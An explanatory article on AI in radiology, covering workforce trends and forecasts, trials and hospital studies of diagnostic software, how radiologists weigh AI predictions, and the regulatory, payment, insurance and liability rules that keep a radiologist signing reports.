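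In Britain, the forecast did not reduce the number of doctors training as radiologists. Hospitals have filled at least 99% of first-year radiology training posts every year since 2013, and applicants per post rose from about four in 2013 to 11 in 2025. More doctors might have applied without the forecast, and applications may have risen across medicine for other reasons, but others filled the places of any who stayed away. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the shortage of radiologists to the number of funded posts.

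The American evidence is less direct. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that radiology has been adding doctors more slowly than other specialties. The forecast can hardly have caused the slow growth between 2010 and 2022 by scaring students away, because a student who chose a specialty in 2017 would have finished training in 2022 or 2023. Reincke also describes radiology as one of the most competitive programmes, and the number of places kept rising. The forecast may have changed which students became radiologists, and perhaps how good they were, but the rise in departures probably contributed far more to the shortage.

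### Forecasts for 2035

Informed people still disagree about whether the profession will grow. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), Beger, Korchi and Agten each independently wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi and Agten are radiologists, and Beger works for GE HealthCare, which makes scanners. All three expect AI to handle most routine reading and a radiologist to remain accountable for the results.

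Korchi expects the profession to expand. AI would extract more information from each scan, such as a patient's likely prognosis, so doctors would order more imaging. Radiologists would oversee the process and speak to patients more often.

Beger expects fewer radiology jobs, with harder work. Radiologists would read the ambiguous, rare or dangerous cases and also be responsible for routine reports that AI had drafted. They would have few of the easy scans that now give some relief between difficult ones. The work might be more interesting and better paid, but each radiologist would produce more, so a department would need fewer of them.

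Agten expects the profession to split. A small group of specialists would handle the hardest cases and supervise the AI, and another group would do ultrasound and needle procedures, which software cannot perform. Everyone else would check AI reports remotely at high volume, for little more than a trainee earns. This forecast has the least direct support of the three, since no health system yet runs autonomous reading on that scale. But it follows from the differences in how radiologists spend their time, because those who now only read scans would be left checking AI reports.

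When the three published their forecasts online, Beger's got the most support among readers who stated a preference, and people who worked with AI in practice leaned towards Beger's or Agten's. This is weak evidence because the readers were volunteers on social media. Several readers disputed the forecasts of fewer jobs, arguing that digital images and voice recognition were also supposed to save time, but radiologists ended up reading more scans.

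Korchi and Beger differ mainly over whether imaging will grow faster than each radiologist's output. If caseloads kept rising at the pace of 2018 to 2025, they would be about 38% higher after ten years, and output per radiologist could rise by as much without reducing the number of jobs. Long-range projections show much slower growth. *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Drake and colleagues, modelled future scans from population growth, ageing, insurance and recent trends. A companion study by Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, modelled the workforce from training places and departures. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*, the two studies project 17–27% more imaging over 30 years, depending on the type of scan, and nearly 26% more radiologists.

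The researchers concluded that today's shortage would last until 2055. But if imaging grows by only 27% in three decades, a tool that raised output per radiologist by more than that would leave the country needing fewer radiologists than it has now, once the present backlog was cleared. The projected workforce, a quarter larger than today's, would then be too large. Some radiologists distrust the forecast. One quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* was "highly skeptical" of any 30-year workforce projection.

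## Trials and hospital data: how well AI reads scans

Software now matches most radiologists at some kinds of reading, but a radiologist still reads nearly every scan. How close the core task appears to automation depends on the kind of evidence. Programs have beaten radiologists on stored images since 2017, but radiologists who use such programs have not always become faster or more accurate, and hospital data are hard to interpret.

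### From single findings to whole scans

In 2017, the year after Hinton's forecast, researchers released CheXNet, a program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It can run on one consumer graphics card and classify a scan in under a second, according to Works in Progress. But pneumonia is one of many things a radiologist looks for on a chest X-ray. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology programs, and most also detect a single finding in one type of image. About 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans.

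Newer programs cover much more of a scan. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) describes Merlin, a general model for abdominal CT that outperformed similar tools. In September 2026 the journal Science published results for RADAR, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed with a hospital in Zhejiang. The abstract of *RADAR* reports that the program learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them, and can identify 146 findings. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), the developers first struggled because a program that compared whole scans with whole reports tended to overlook small abnormalities. After watching radiologists check one organ at a time, they designed RADAR to match each organ with the part of the report about it.

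Researchers usually measure such programs by AUC, the chance that a program scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. RADAR averaged 0.913 across the 146 findings, and it was more accurate on average than 23 of the 26 radiologists who read the same scans.

A program can have a high AUC for each finding and still produce an unusable report. A program that checks for 146 findings and wrongly flags each absent one 5% of the time would raise about seven false alarms on a typical scan. Tests on stored images may also be a poor measure of how well radiologists read scans in everyday practice. Works in Progress cites a study of 27 mammogram readers that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy on real patients.

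General-purpose AI models have improved quickly on harder cases. On the 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's newest model got 51%.

The second version of the test, with 200 cases, also asks for a confidence rating and allows "I don't know" as an answer. A confident right answer earns up to ten points, a confident wrong one loses up to ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who answers every case with full confidence and gets 60% right therefore scores 400 out of 2,000, while one who answers half the cases correctly with full confidence and declines the rest scores 1,000. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously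 confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models came close to radiologists on accuracy alone, but that with confidence included, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Newer models have come out since that test and may do better. But the researchers chose unusually difficult cases, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI reads the ordinary scans that fill most of a radiologist's day.

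### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

A program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Hospitals use different equipment and record information differently, and a program can rely on details unrelated to disease. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a program trained there could score well partly by recognising that machine's images. It would do worse at a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone.

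Developers also tend to train programs on clear images whose diagnosis several experts agree on. That leaves out many blurred or badly angled images, and the mild and ambiguous cases that doctors find hardest. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they cause bright streaks. Testing often misses such problems. Of the programs in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

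RADAR's performance fell much less at outside centres. Its average AUC was 0.913 at its own centre and about 0.895 at eight others. For 17 urgent conditions in 27,267 emergency scans, it was 0.904. The fall of 0.018 at outside centres is not directly comparable with a fall in percentage points of accuracy, and those centres could test only 68 to 136 of the findings. Still, the result suggests that a model need not perform much worse at a new hospital. Because the outside tests used past scans, they did not measure how doctors would respond to RADAR's findings or whether patients would benefit.

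### What radiologists do with a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an accurate AI program helps the doctors who use it. The study recruited 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely. They assessed chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford with no other information, with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, or with both. For each possible abnormality, they used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

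The AI used only the image but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's, but it did not significantly improve their average accuracy, and it slowed them down by 4%. Access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, which suggests that they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combines gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it gave an abnormality a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent.

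To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

Combining the two correctly would make b and d both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

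Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI gives a prediction that is 16 times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the probability should rise to 80%. With the estimated weights, and leaving out a constant in the model, it rises only to 38%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist has already taken a faint shadow into account and puts the probability of an abnormality at 50%. The AI then gives a prediction that is four times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent, but only because of the same shadow. The probability should stay at 50%, but with the estimated weights it rises to 59%. Counting the same evidence twice explains why uncertain predictions did harm.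 Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make decisions worse if radiologists weigh their own information correctly.

The researchers then calculated how best to divide cases between radiologists and AI, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's is free. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if missing the abnormality costs less than $100. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division that minimised errors also saved about half the cost of radiologists' time.

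This would save radiologists less work than it seems, because the calculation covers one finding at a time. A radiologist who has to look at the X-ray for another reason saves little by leaving one finding to the AI. If there were ten independent findings and the AI could decide half of the cases for each, only about one X-ray in 1,000 would need no radiologist. The real share would be much higher, since an X-ray that is clearly normal in one respect is usually normal in others, but still less than half.

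RADAR's results with radiologists were better. With its help, the 26 radiologists' sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities they found, rose by about 10%, and their reading time fell by 30.7%. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, in which Agarwal and colleagues used an AI from 2019 and chest X-rays that took less than three minutes each. A senior doctor may need 20 to 30 minutes for an abdominal CT, so there is more time to save. RADAR also highlights the suspicious area, which is easier to check than a probability alone. But the rise in sensitivity is not enough to show that the radiologists became more accurate overall, because false alarms may also have risen.

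### Breast screening, then and now

Promising experiments with mammogram software have misled hospitals before. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists were more accurate when they used computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on breast X-rays. The FDA approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists an extra $7 per mammogram for using it. By 2010, radiologists were using it for about 74% of American mammograms.

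The software's results in ordinary clinics were disappointing. Works in Progress describes a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Other research found that adding a second radiologist detected more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back for further tests, whereas the software increased callbacks by 10% without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

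Radiologists may have relied on the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists using it found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while another group without it found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers the software had missed, so the specialists using it may have assumed that unmarked images were clean. Differences in skill between the two groups could explain part of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite mistake, with radiologists relying too little on a fairly accurate program. Radiologists could make both mistakes if they have no good way to tell how far to trust a particular program.

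Modern software has done much better in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

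| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed after a clear screening, within about two years) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologist readings per mammogram | About 1.1 | 2 |

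The numbers of cancers found at screening can be derived from the other published figures, and they match the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The figure of about 1.1 readings per mammogram comes from the 44% reduction in reading work reported on the same page. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results at the time.

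The evidence that AI reduced interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was at most 20% worse than standard screening, and AI met that standard.

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the women who had them, and a two-year follow-up is too short to show how many were harmless.

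All of the saved work came from dropping the second reader for most mammograms. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same rule would save no readings. A radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, usually with the software's marks, so the trial did not measure how many cancers the software would have found by itself.

### Blood clots in the lung

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines what happens after hospitals adopt AI software that looks for blood clots in the lung. It analyses 117,063 CT scans from an American hospital system that installed the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and highlights the suspicious area. A radiologist still makes the diagnosis and signs the report.

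In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the software to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. Some radiologists still rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none.

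Later scans give little evidence of who was right. When a radiologist had rejected the software's flag and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the software found a clot in 31% of cases. But the published percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and some may have developed a clot between scans. When both had found a clot the first time, both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans, perhaps because treatment had worked.

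The software did not noticeably speed up diagnosis. The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the software and 3.72 hours after. That includes waiting for the scan, so reading itself could have become faster without much effect on the total. The software's alerts also came too late to reorder the queue. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open.

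The monthly number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed about the same. The hospital may have concentrated the work among fewer people rather than doubled their productivity, because the number of radiologists signing the scans fell from 309 to 187. The period before the software was also longer, which left more time for radiologists to join and leave. Ten scans a month are also a tiny part of a radiologist's work. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the different installation dates to estimate the software's own effect.

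Experiments had suggested larger benefits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Chen and co-authors in which AI reduced reading time by 27%. But they also cite a study by Schmuelling and co-authors that found reporting was no faster nine months after a hospital installed software to detect lung clots.

The study also gives a rough idea of how many clots the software would miss without radiologists. They and the software agreed on 96.7% of scans, but agreement is easy when most scans show no clot. Radiologists and the software both found a clot in 8.9% of scans, and radiologists alone found one in another 1.6%. Used alone, the software would therefore have missed about 15% of the clots that radiologists diagnosed. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, but an untreated clot in the lung kills more than 30% of patients.

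### Drafted reports and changes in practice

Some newer programs draft the whole report. *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, an article by Harrison.ai, describes a 2026 study in the American Journal of Roentgenology in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham judged four AI systems' draft reports on 212 chest X-rays. The radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the drafts from the best system, Harrison.Rad 1, and between 16% and 57% from the others. The company's newer model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, has passed part of the exam that certifies British radiologists, according to Axis Imaging News' *Harrison.ai Unveils Radiology AI Model*.

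With an acceptable draft, the radiologist doesn't have to write the report but still has to look at the image. Suppose a chest X-ray takes three minutes, two to look at the image and one to dictate the report. If the radiologist still looks at every image and can use 75.5% of the drafts unchanged, the average saving is about 45 seconds, or a quarter of the time. Correcting bad drafts would reduce that saving. The acceptance rate does not measure how many errors radiologists missed in the drafts they accepted, or how serious the errors were in the drafts they rejected.

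Swedish breast screening is the clearest case of hospitals reorganising their work around AI. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says that many regions have begun using the AI method and that adopting it mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. Screening may therefore change much faster than telephone exchanges did, since AT&T had to change its telephones, directories and prices to automate them.

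Other hospitals may give up some of the time savings to protect doctors' skills. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital that helped develop RADAR, worries that junior doctors who write expert-level reports with AI will fall back to a junior level without it. She wants doctors to read each scan before comparing their findings with the AI's, which could catch mistakes but would save little reading time. Research on colonoscopies provides some evidence for her concern. In a Polish observational study described by The Decoder, doctors who regularly used AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations when they worked without it, down from 28.4%.

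Adoption figures give a limited picture of how much AI does. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI. That share is probably higher now, but it includes anyone who uses one program on a few scans. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Widespread use also does not prove that software is useful, as shown by computer-aided detection, which came to be used on 74% of American mammograms.

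### How much reading AI can do alone

Amodei claims that the most technical part of the radiologist's job has gone away. This is partly right about what the software can do but wrong about how hospitals use it, since they have hardly automated that part of the job. On stored images, AI alone is at least as accurate as most radiologists at detecting specified findings on chest X-rays and a wide range of abnormalities on abdominal CT. It is also good at identifying scans where a particular abnormality is very unlikely. It is less reliable on difficult cases where it should indicate uncertainty, and at writing complete reports that need no correction.

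MASAI's results suggest how much work would disappear if software read some scans alone. The 44% reduction in readings means that about 88% of the mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of two. If those mammograms needed no reader, hospitals would save the same amount of work again, and the average would fall from about 1.1 readings per mammogram to about 0.24. Testing whether this is safe would require a trial in which radiologists never see the low-risk mammograms, and hospitals would also need legal permission to work that way.

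## Legal and insurance rules that keep a radiologist in the role

Five sets of rules currently prevent American hospitals from letting software sign radiology reports, however accurate the software is. Any one of them is enough to keep a doctor in the role.

| Requirement | Main text | What it demands | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device approval | FDA device classes, such as 21 CFR 886.1100 for eye-screening software | Evidence that the tool is safe without a doctor reading the image | The FDA, when a company applies |
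| State licence | Medical practice laws, such as sections 6521 and 6522 of New York's Education Law | Only a licensed person may diagnose disease | State legislatures |
| Medicare payment | 42 CFR 415.102 and 415.120 | A physician personally does the reading | Medicare or Congress |
| Malpractice cover | Each insurer's policy | A physician reviews and signs the report | Insurers |
| Hospital rules | 42 CFR 482.26 | The practitioner who interprets the scan signs the report | Medicare, and partly each hospital's medical staff |

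### Approval as an autonomous tool

According to Works in Progress, the FDA divides imaging software into assistive tools, whose output a licensed doctor must review and sign, and autonomous tools, which may give a result without a doctor reading the image. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that the tool performs as well as a product already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will reject any image it cannot read reliably, because with no doctor involved, a fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

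Companies have overwhelmingly taken the easier route. According to slides from the National Academies, 1,451 AI devices had FDA clearance in 2026, 1,104 of them for radiology. Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist and executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, wrote in April 2026 that current systems were approved only to support doctors' decisions.

More capable software has so far entered the same category. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a program that the FDA cleared as a detection aid. It is built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Two programs that draft whole reports for a radiologist to finish have received the FDA's "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but does not permit sales. One is Aidoc's (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation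 for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), and the other is Harrison.ai's (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

Works in Progress adds that a company needs new approval each time it retrains a model, so products in hospitals lag behind the best technology. One class of device, set out in eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, now lets a company avoid repeated approvals by agreeing with the FDA in advance on the changes it may make. But this class covers software that takes measurements from images, not software that diagnoses.

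### IDx-DR, which works without a doctor

The best-known autonomous tool in the United States, Digital Diagnostics' IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 and created a new class of device for it. The rules for the class, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require the maker to test accuracy under realistic conditions and to measure how much the results vary with the camera and the person using it. The maker must also train the staff who take the photographs and test whether the training works. The label must warn that the software screens only for the diseases listed, and that patients need follow-up care.

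IDx-DR may examine only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. According to Works in Progress, each photograph must measure at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a summary of the version in FDA's *K203629* (2021), lists a 45-degree view with at least 22 pixels per degree, which is nearly the same. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. The regulation requires the maker to guard against failures that could produce a wrong report. Refusing bad pictures is one way to do that, though the regulation doesn't explicitly mention it.

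In tests, the 2021 version gave a result for 95.18% of patients' final sets of photographs. It detected 87.69% of cases and correctly cleared 90.07% of people without the disease. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 eligible patients, 20% of them have the disease, and bad photographs are equally common among the sick and the healthy. The software gives no result for about 48 patients, finds 167 of the remaining 190 cases and wrongly flags 76 healthy people. Specialists see all 291 of the patients who were flagged or got no result. The other 709, including 23 with the disease, go home without a doctor looking at their photographs.

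Digital Diagnostics carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse a clinic for damages that result from its software's errors, provided the clinic followed the FDA label exactly. The promise would not cover a clinic that screened a teenager or someone already diagnosed with retinopathy.

This arrangement would be hard to copy in most of radiology. IDx-DR checks for one disease, and doubtful cases can go to a specialist. A report on an abdominal CT covers dozens of organs and possible diseases, so a company making the same promise would be insuring against anything its software might miss.

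### Payment, licences and signatures

Medicare pays separately for taking a scan and for interpreting it. According to a trade article in Radiology Today (2015), a technologist may take the scan under a doctor's supervision, but a physician must interpret it. A hospital that removed the doctor would lose the fee for interpretation.

Medicare makes an exception for retinal screening by autonomous software, which it pays for under a separate billing code, 92229, so its payment system can accommodate a test that no doctor reads. Most other payments for AI add to the doctor's fee instead of replacing it, as the extra $7 for computer-aided mammography did. *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* (Yesil, 2026) reports that hospitals can now bill Medicare when software checks an existing chest CT for lung nodules and calcium in the heart's arteries. That gives hospitals a reason to buy AI, but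 not to employ fewer radiologists.

State law is a separate obstacle. New York counts diagnosing disease as practising medicine, which only licensed people may do. A radiologist who reads scans from home for a hospital in another state generally needs a licence where the hospital is. No state licenses software as a physician. IDx-DR probably avoids the problem because a licensed practitioner prescribes the test. A hospital might argue that a doctor who orders a scan likewise prescribes the software's reading, but courts have had few chances to rule on that argument.

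Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also meet federal conditions, one of which requires the radiologist or other practitioner who performs the service to sign "reports of his or her interpretations" (NCDHHS, *42 CFR 482.26*; FindLaw, *Condition of participation*, last updated in January 2025). Under older guidance, federal inspectors should check that the person who signed a report also read the scan, which would rule out a doctor who merely approved the software's drafts in bulk.

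These conditions protect radiologists less than they protect doctors in general. A radiologist must supervise the X-ray and CT service, but needs to interpret only the tests that the hospital's medical staff think require a radiologist's knowledge. A hospital could therefore let emergency doctors read simple X-rays with AI's help, without any change in federal law. Radiologists would lose that work, although a practitioner would still sign each report.

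### Why insurers exclude AI diagnoses

Even if Medicare and the state allowed software to sign reports, the hospital would need an insurer to cover the software's mistakes. Errors in diagnosis account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts. According to Works in Progress, standard policies now often limit cover to readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, with wording such as "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The insurer Berkley uses a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

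Insurers worry that one fault can injure many patients at once. Suppose a radiologist who reads 15,000 scans a year has a blind spot and misses one extra cancer in every 1,000 scans, or 15 a year. A program with the same blind spot that reads ten million scans misses 10,000 extra cancers. The cost per scan is the same, but an insurer that covers hundreds of radiologists can expect their blind spots to differ and their bad years to fall at different times, while the claims against a single program all arrive together.

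An insurer could deal with this by charging more or capping its payments, as insurers do for earthquakes. But it would need data on how often the software fails in practice, and hospitals cannot easily collect that data while nobody will insure them to run the software without a radiologist. IDx-DR avoided this problem because its maker, Digital Diagnostics, took on the risk. Seth notes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that radiology vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. As long as a radiologist is responsible for errors, a vendor has little reason to accept that responsibility as Digital Diagnostics does.

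### How jurors assign blame

Few lawsuits over AI and radiology have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality, in one case bleeding in the brain, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

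A second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, gave 282 people a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the warning.

| Experiment | How the radiologist missed the brain bleed | Jurors who sided against the radiologist |
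|---|---|---|
| Brown University | No AI involved | 56% |
| Brown University | AI missed it too | 50% |
| Brown University | AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often it wrongly cleared scans | 33% |
| Brown University | AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| Penn State | AI found it; radiologist read the scan once | Nearly 75% |
| Penn State | AI found it; radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

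So a radiologist who overrules the AI and is wrong is in a worse position than one who never had AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with the software, even when that means unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

Reading the scan twice seems to remove most of the penalty, since 53% is close to the result with no AI. However, the two figures come from separate experiments. A hospital that adopted this precaution would also lose much of the time AI could save.

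The same pattern appears outside radiology. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on appointed medical experts instead of juries. Participants judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated following it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for following and rejecting it differed little.

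The participants were volunteers who read short summaries alone, with no lawyers, opposing experts or discussion with other jurors. Most real claims settle before trial, though lawyers presumably consider what a jury would do when they settle. Every version also included a doctor to blame, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a hospital that had used software alone.

Michael Bernstein, who led the Brown research, has begun to study that situation. In an interview with the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), he said hospitals that let software clear some scans should pay close attention to the risk score below which no radiologist reads the scan. A lower cut-off leaves more scans for radiologists to read, but it makes a missed cancer easier to defend in court.

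The experiments suggest that liability could keep radiologists employed while making their judgement less useful. Hospitals need a doctor to take responsibility for the result, and it is often safest for that doctor to agree with the machine. A radiologist who does this would be like the seed inspector who only signs certificates.

### Mitchell Katz and the case for changing the rules

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, a doctor who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, said that the rules were now the main obstacle to replacing many radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", he told a panel organised by Crain's New York Business, if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Katz wanted AI to read images first and radiologists to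 check the ones it marked as abnormal. He expected major savings and better access to breast screening, and he asked other hospital heads why they shouldn't press New York to change its regulations. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital system with little money to spare, said it would be a "game-changer".

Radiologists objected. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patients' deaths. Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it supported technology that strengthened physicians' judgement but not technology that replaced it. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department and once reported to Katz's deputy there, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

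Seth's reply focused on liability. Without a radiologist, the hospital, the referring doctor and the vendor could each blame the others, and the patient would bear the risk in the meantime. Seth also doubted the savings, because radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. That figure may understate what hospitals could save, since many American radiologists work for private groups and bill separately. It also leaves out the value of faster results. Seth accepted that autonomous reading will probably become viable once developers have tested it widely and someone has settled who is responsible for errors.

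David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, claimed more narrowly on the same panel that a negative result from the AI was wrong only about three times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. He later complained that people had misrepresented him. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes his clarification, which used the same number. He said AI correctly reads essentially negative scans in low-risk patients 99.97% of the time, "as good as a radiologist".

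Lubarsky's figure is less impressive than it sounds because cancer is rare in screening. If 50 of 10,000 low-risk women have cancer, a program that cleared everybody would be right 99.5% of the time. A program that was wrong only three times would have to find about 47 of the 50 cancers, which would still be excellent. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 15 in 10,000 women in the AI group developed cancer within roughly two years of a clear screening, but the group was not all low-risk, and some of the cancers may have been invisible at the time of screening. Lubarsky's figure therefore depends on who counts as low-risk and how long the hospital waited for missed cancers to appear, and neither Radiology Business nor Rad AI reports those details.

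Rad AI describes Lubarsky's position as an argument for triage, not replacement. Katz's proposal was much the same, since he also wanted radiologists to read whatever the software flagged. The difference between triage and replacement may matter little to someone who reads mammograms for a living, because about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and software that cleared most of them would take over most of the reading.

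Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Katz, Lubarsky and Scott have budgets to balance, the union represents doctors who might lose their jobs, and Seth's company sells products that radiologists use.

### Autonomous reading in Europe

Europe now permits what Katz asked for, at least in breast screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that reports on clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, not women with symptoms (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). An earlier certificate allowed Vara's software to serve as an independent second reader.

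The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained an earlier European certificate for autonomous reading in 2022, for software that reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. European radiologists still read many normal chest X-rays.

Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, writes in a company post that the obstacle "had little to do with the performance of the algorithms". He attributes it to the risk that software that did well in a study would do worse later, with new machines, new clinics or a different group of women, and to the EU AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems. Vara responded with a monitoring system that tracks each clinic's equipment, cancer detection and recalls for further tests. If the numbers move outside set limits, the clinic goes back to having radiologists read everything.

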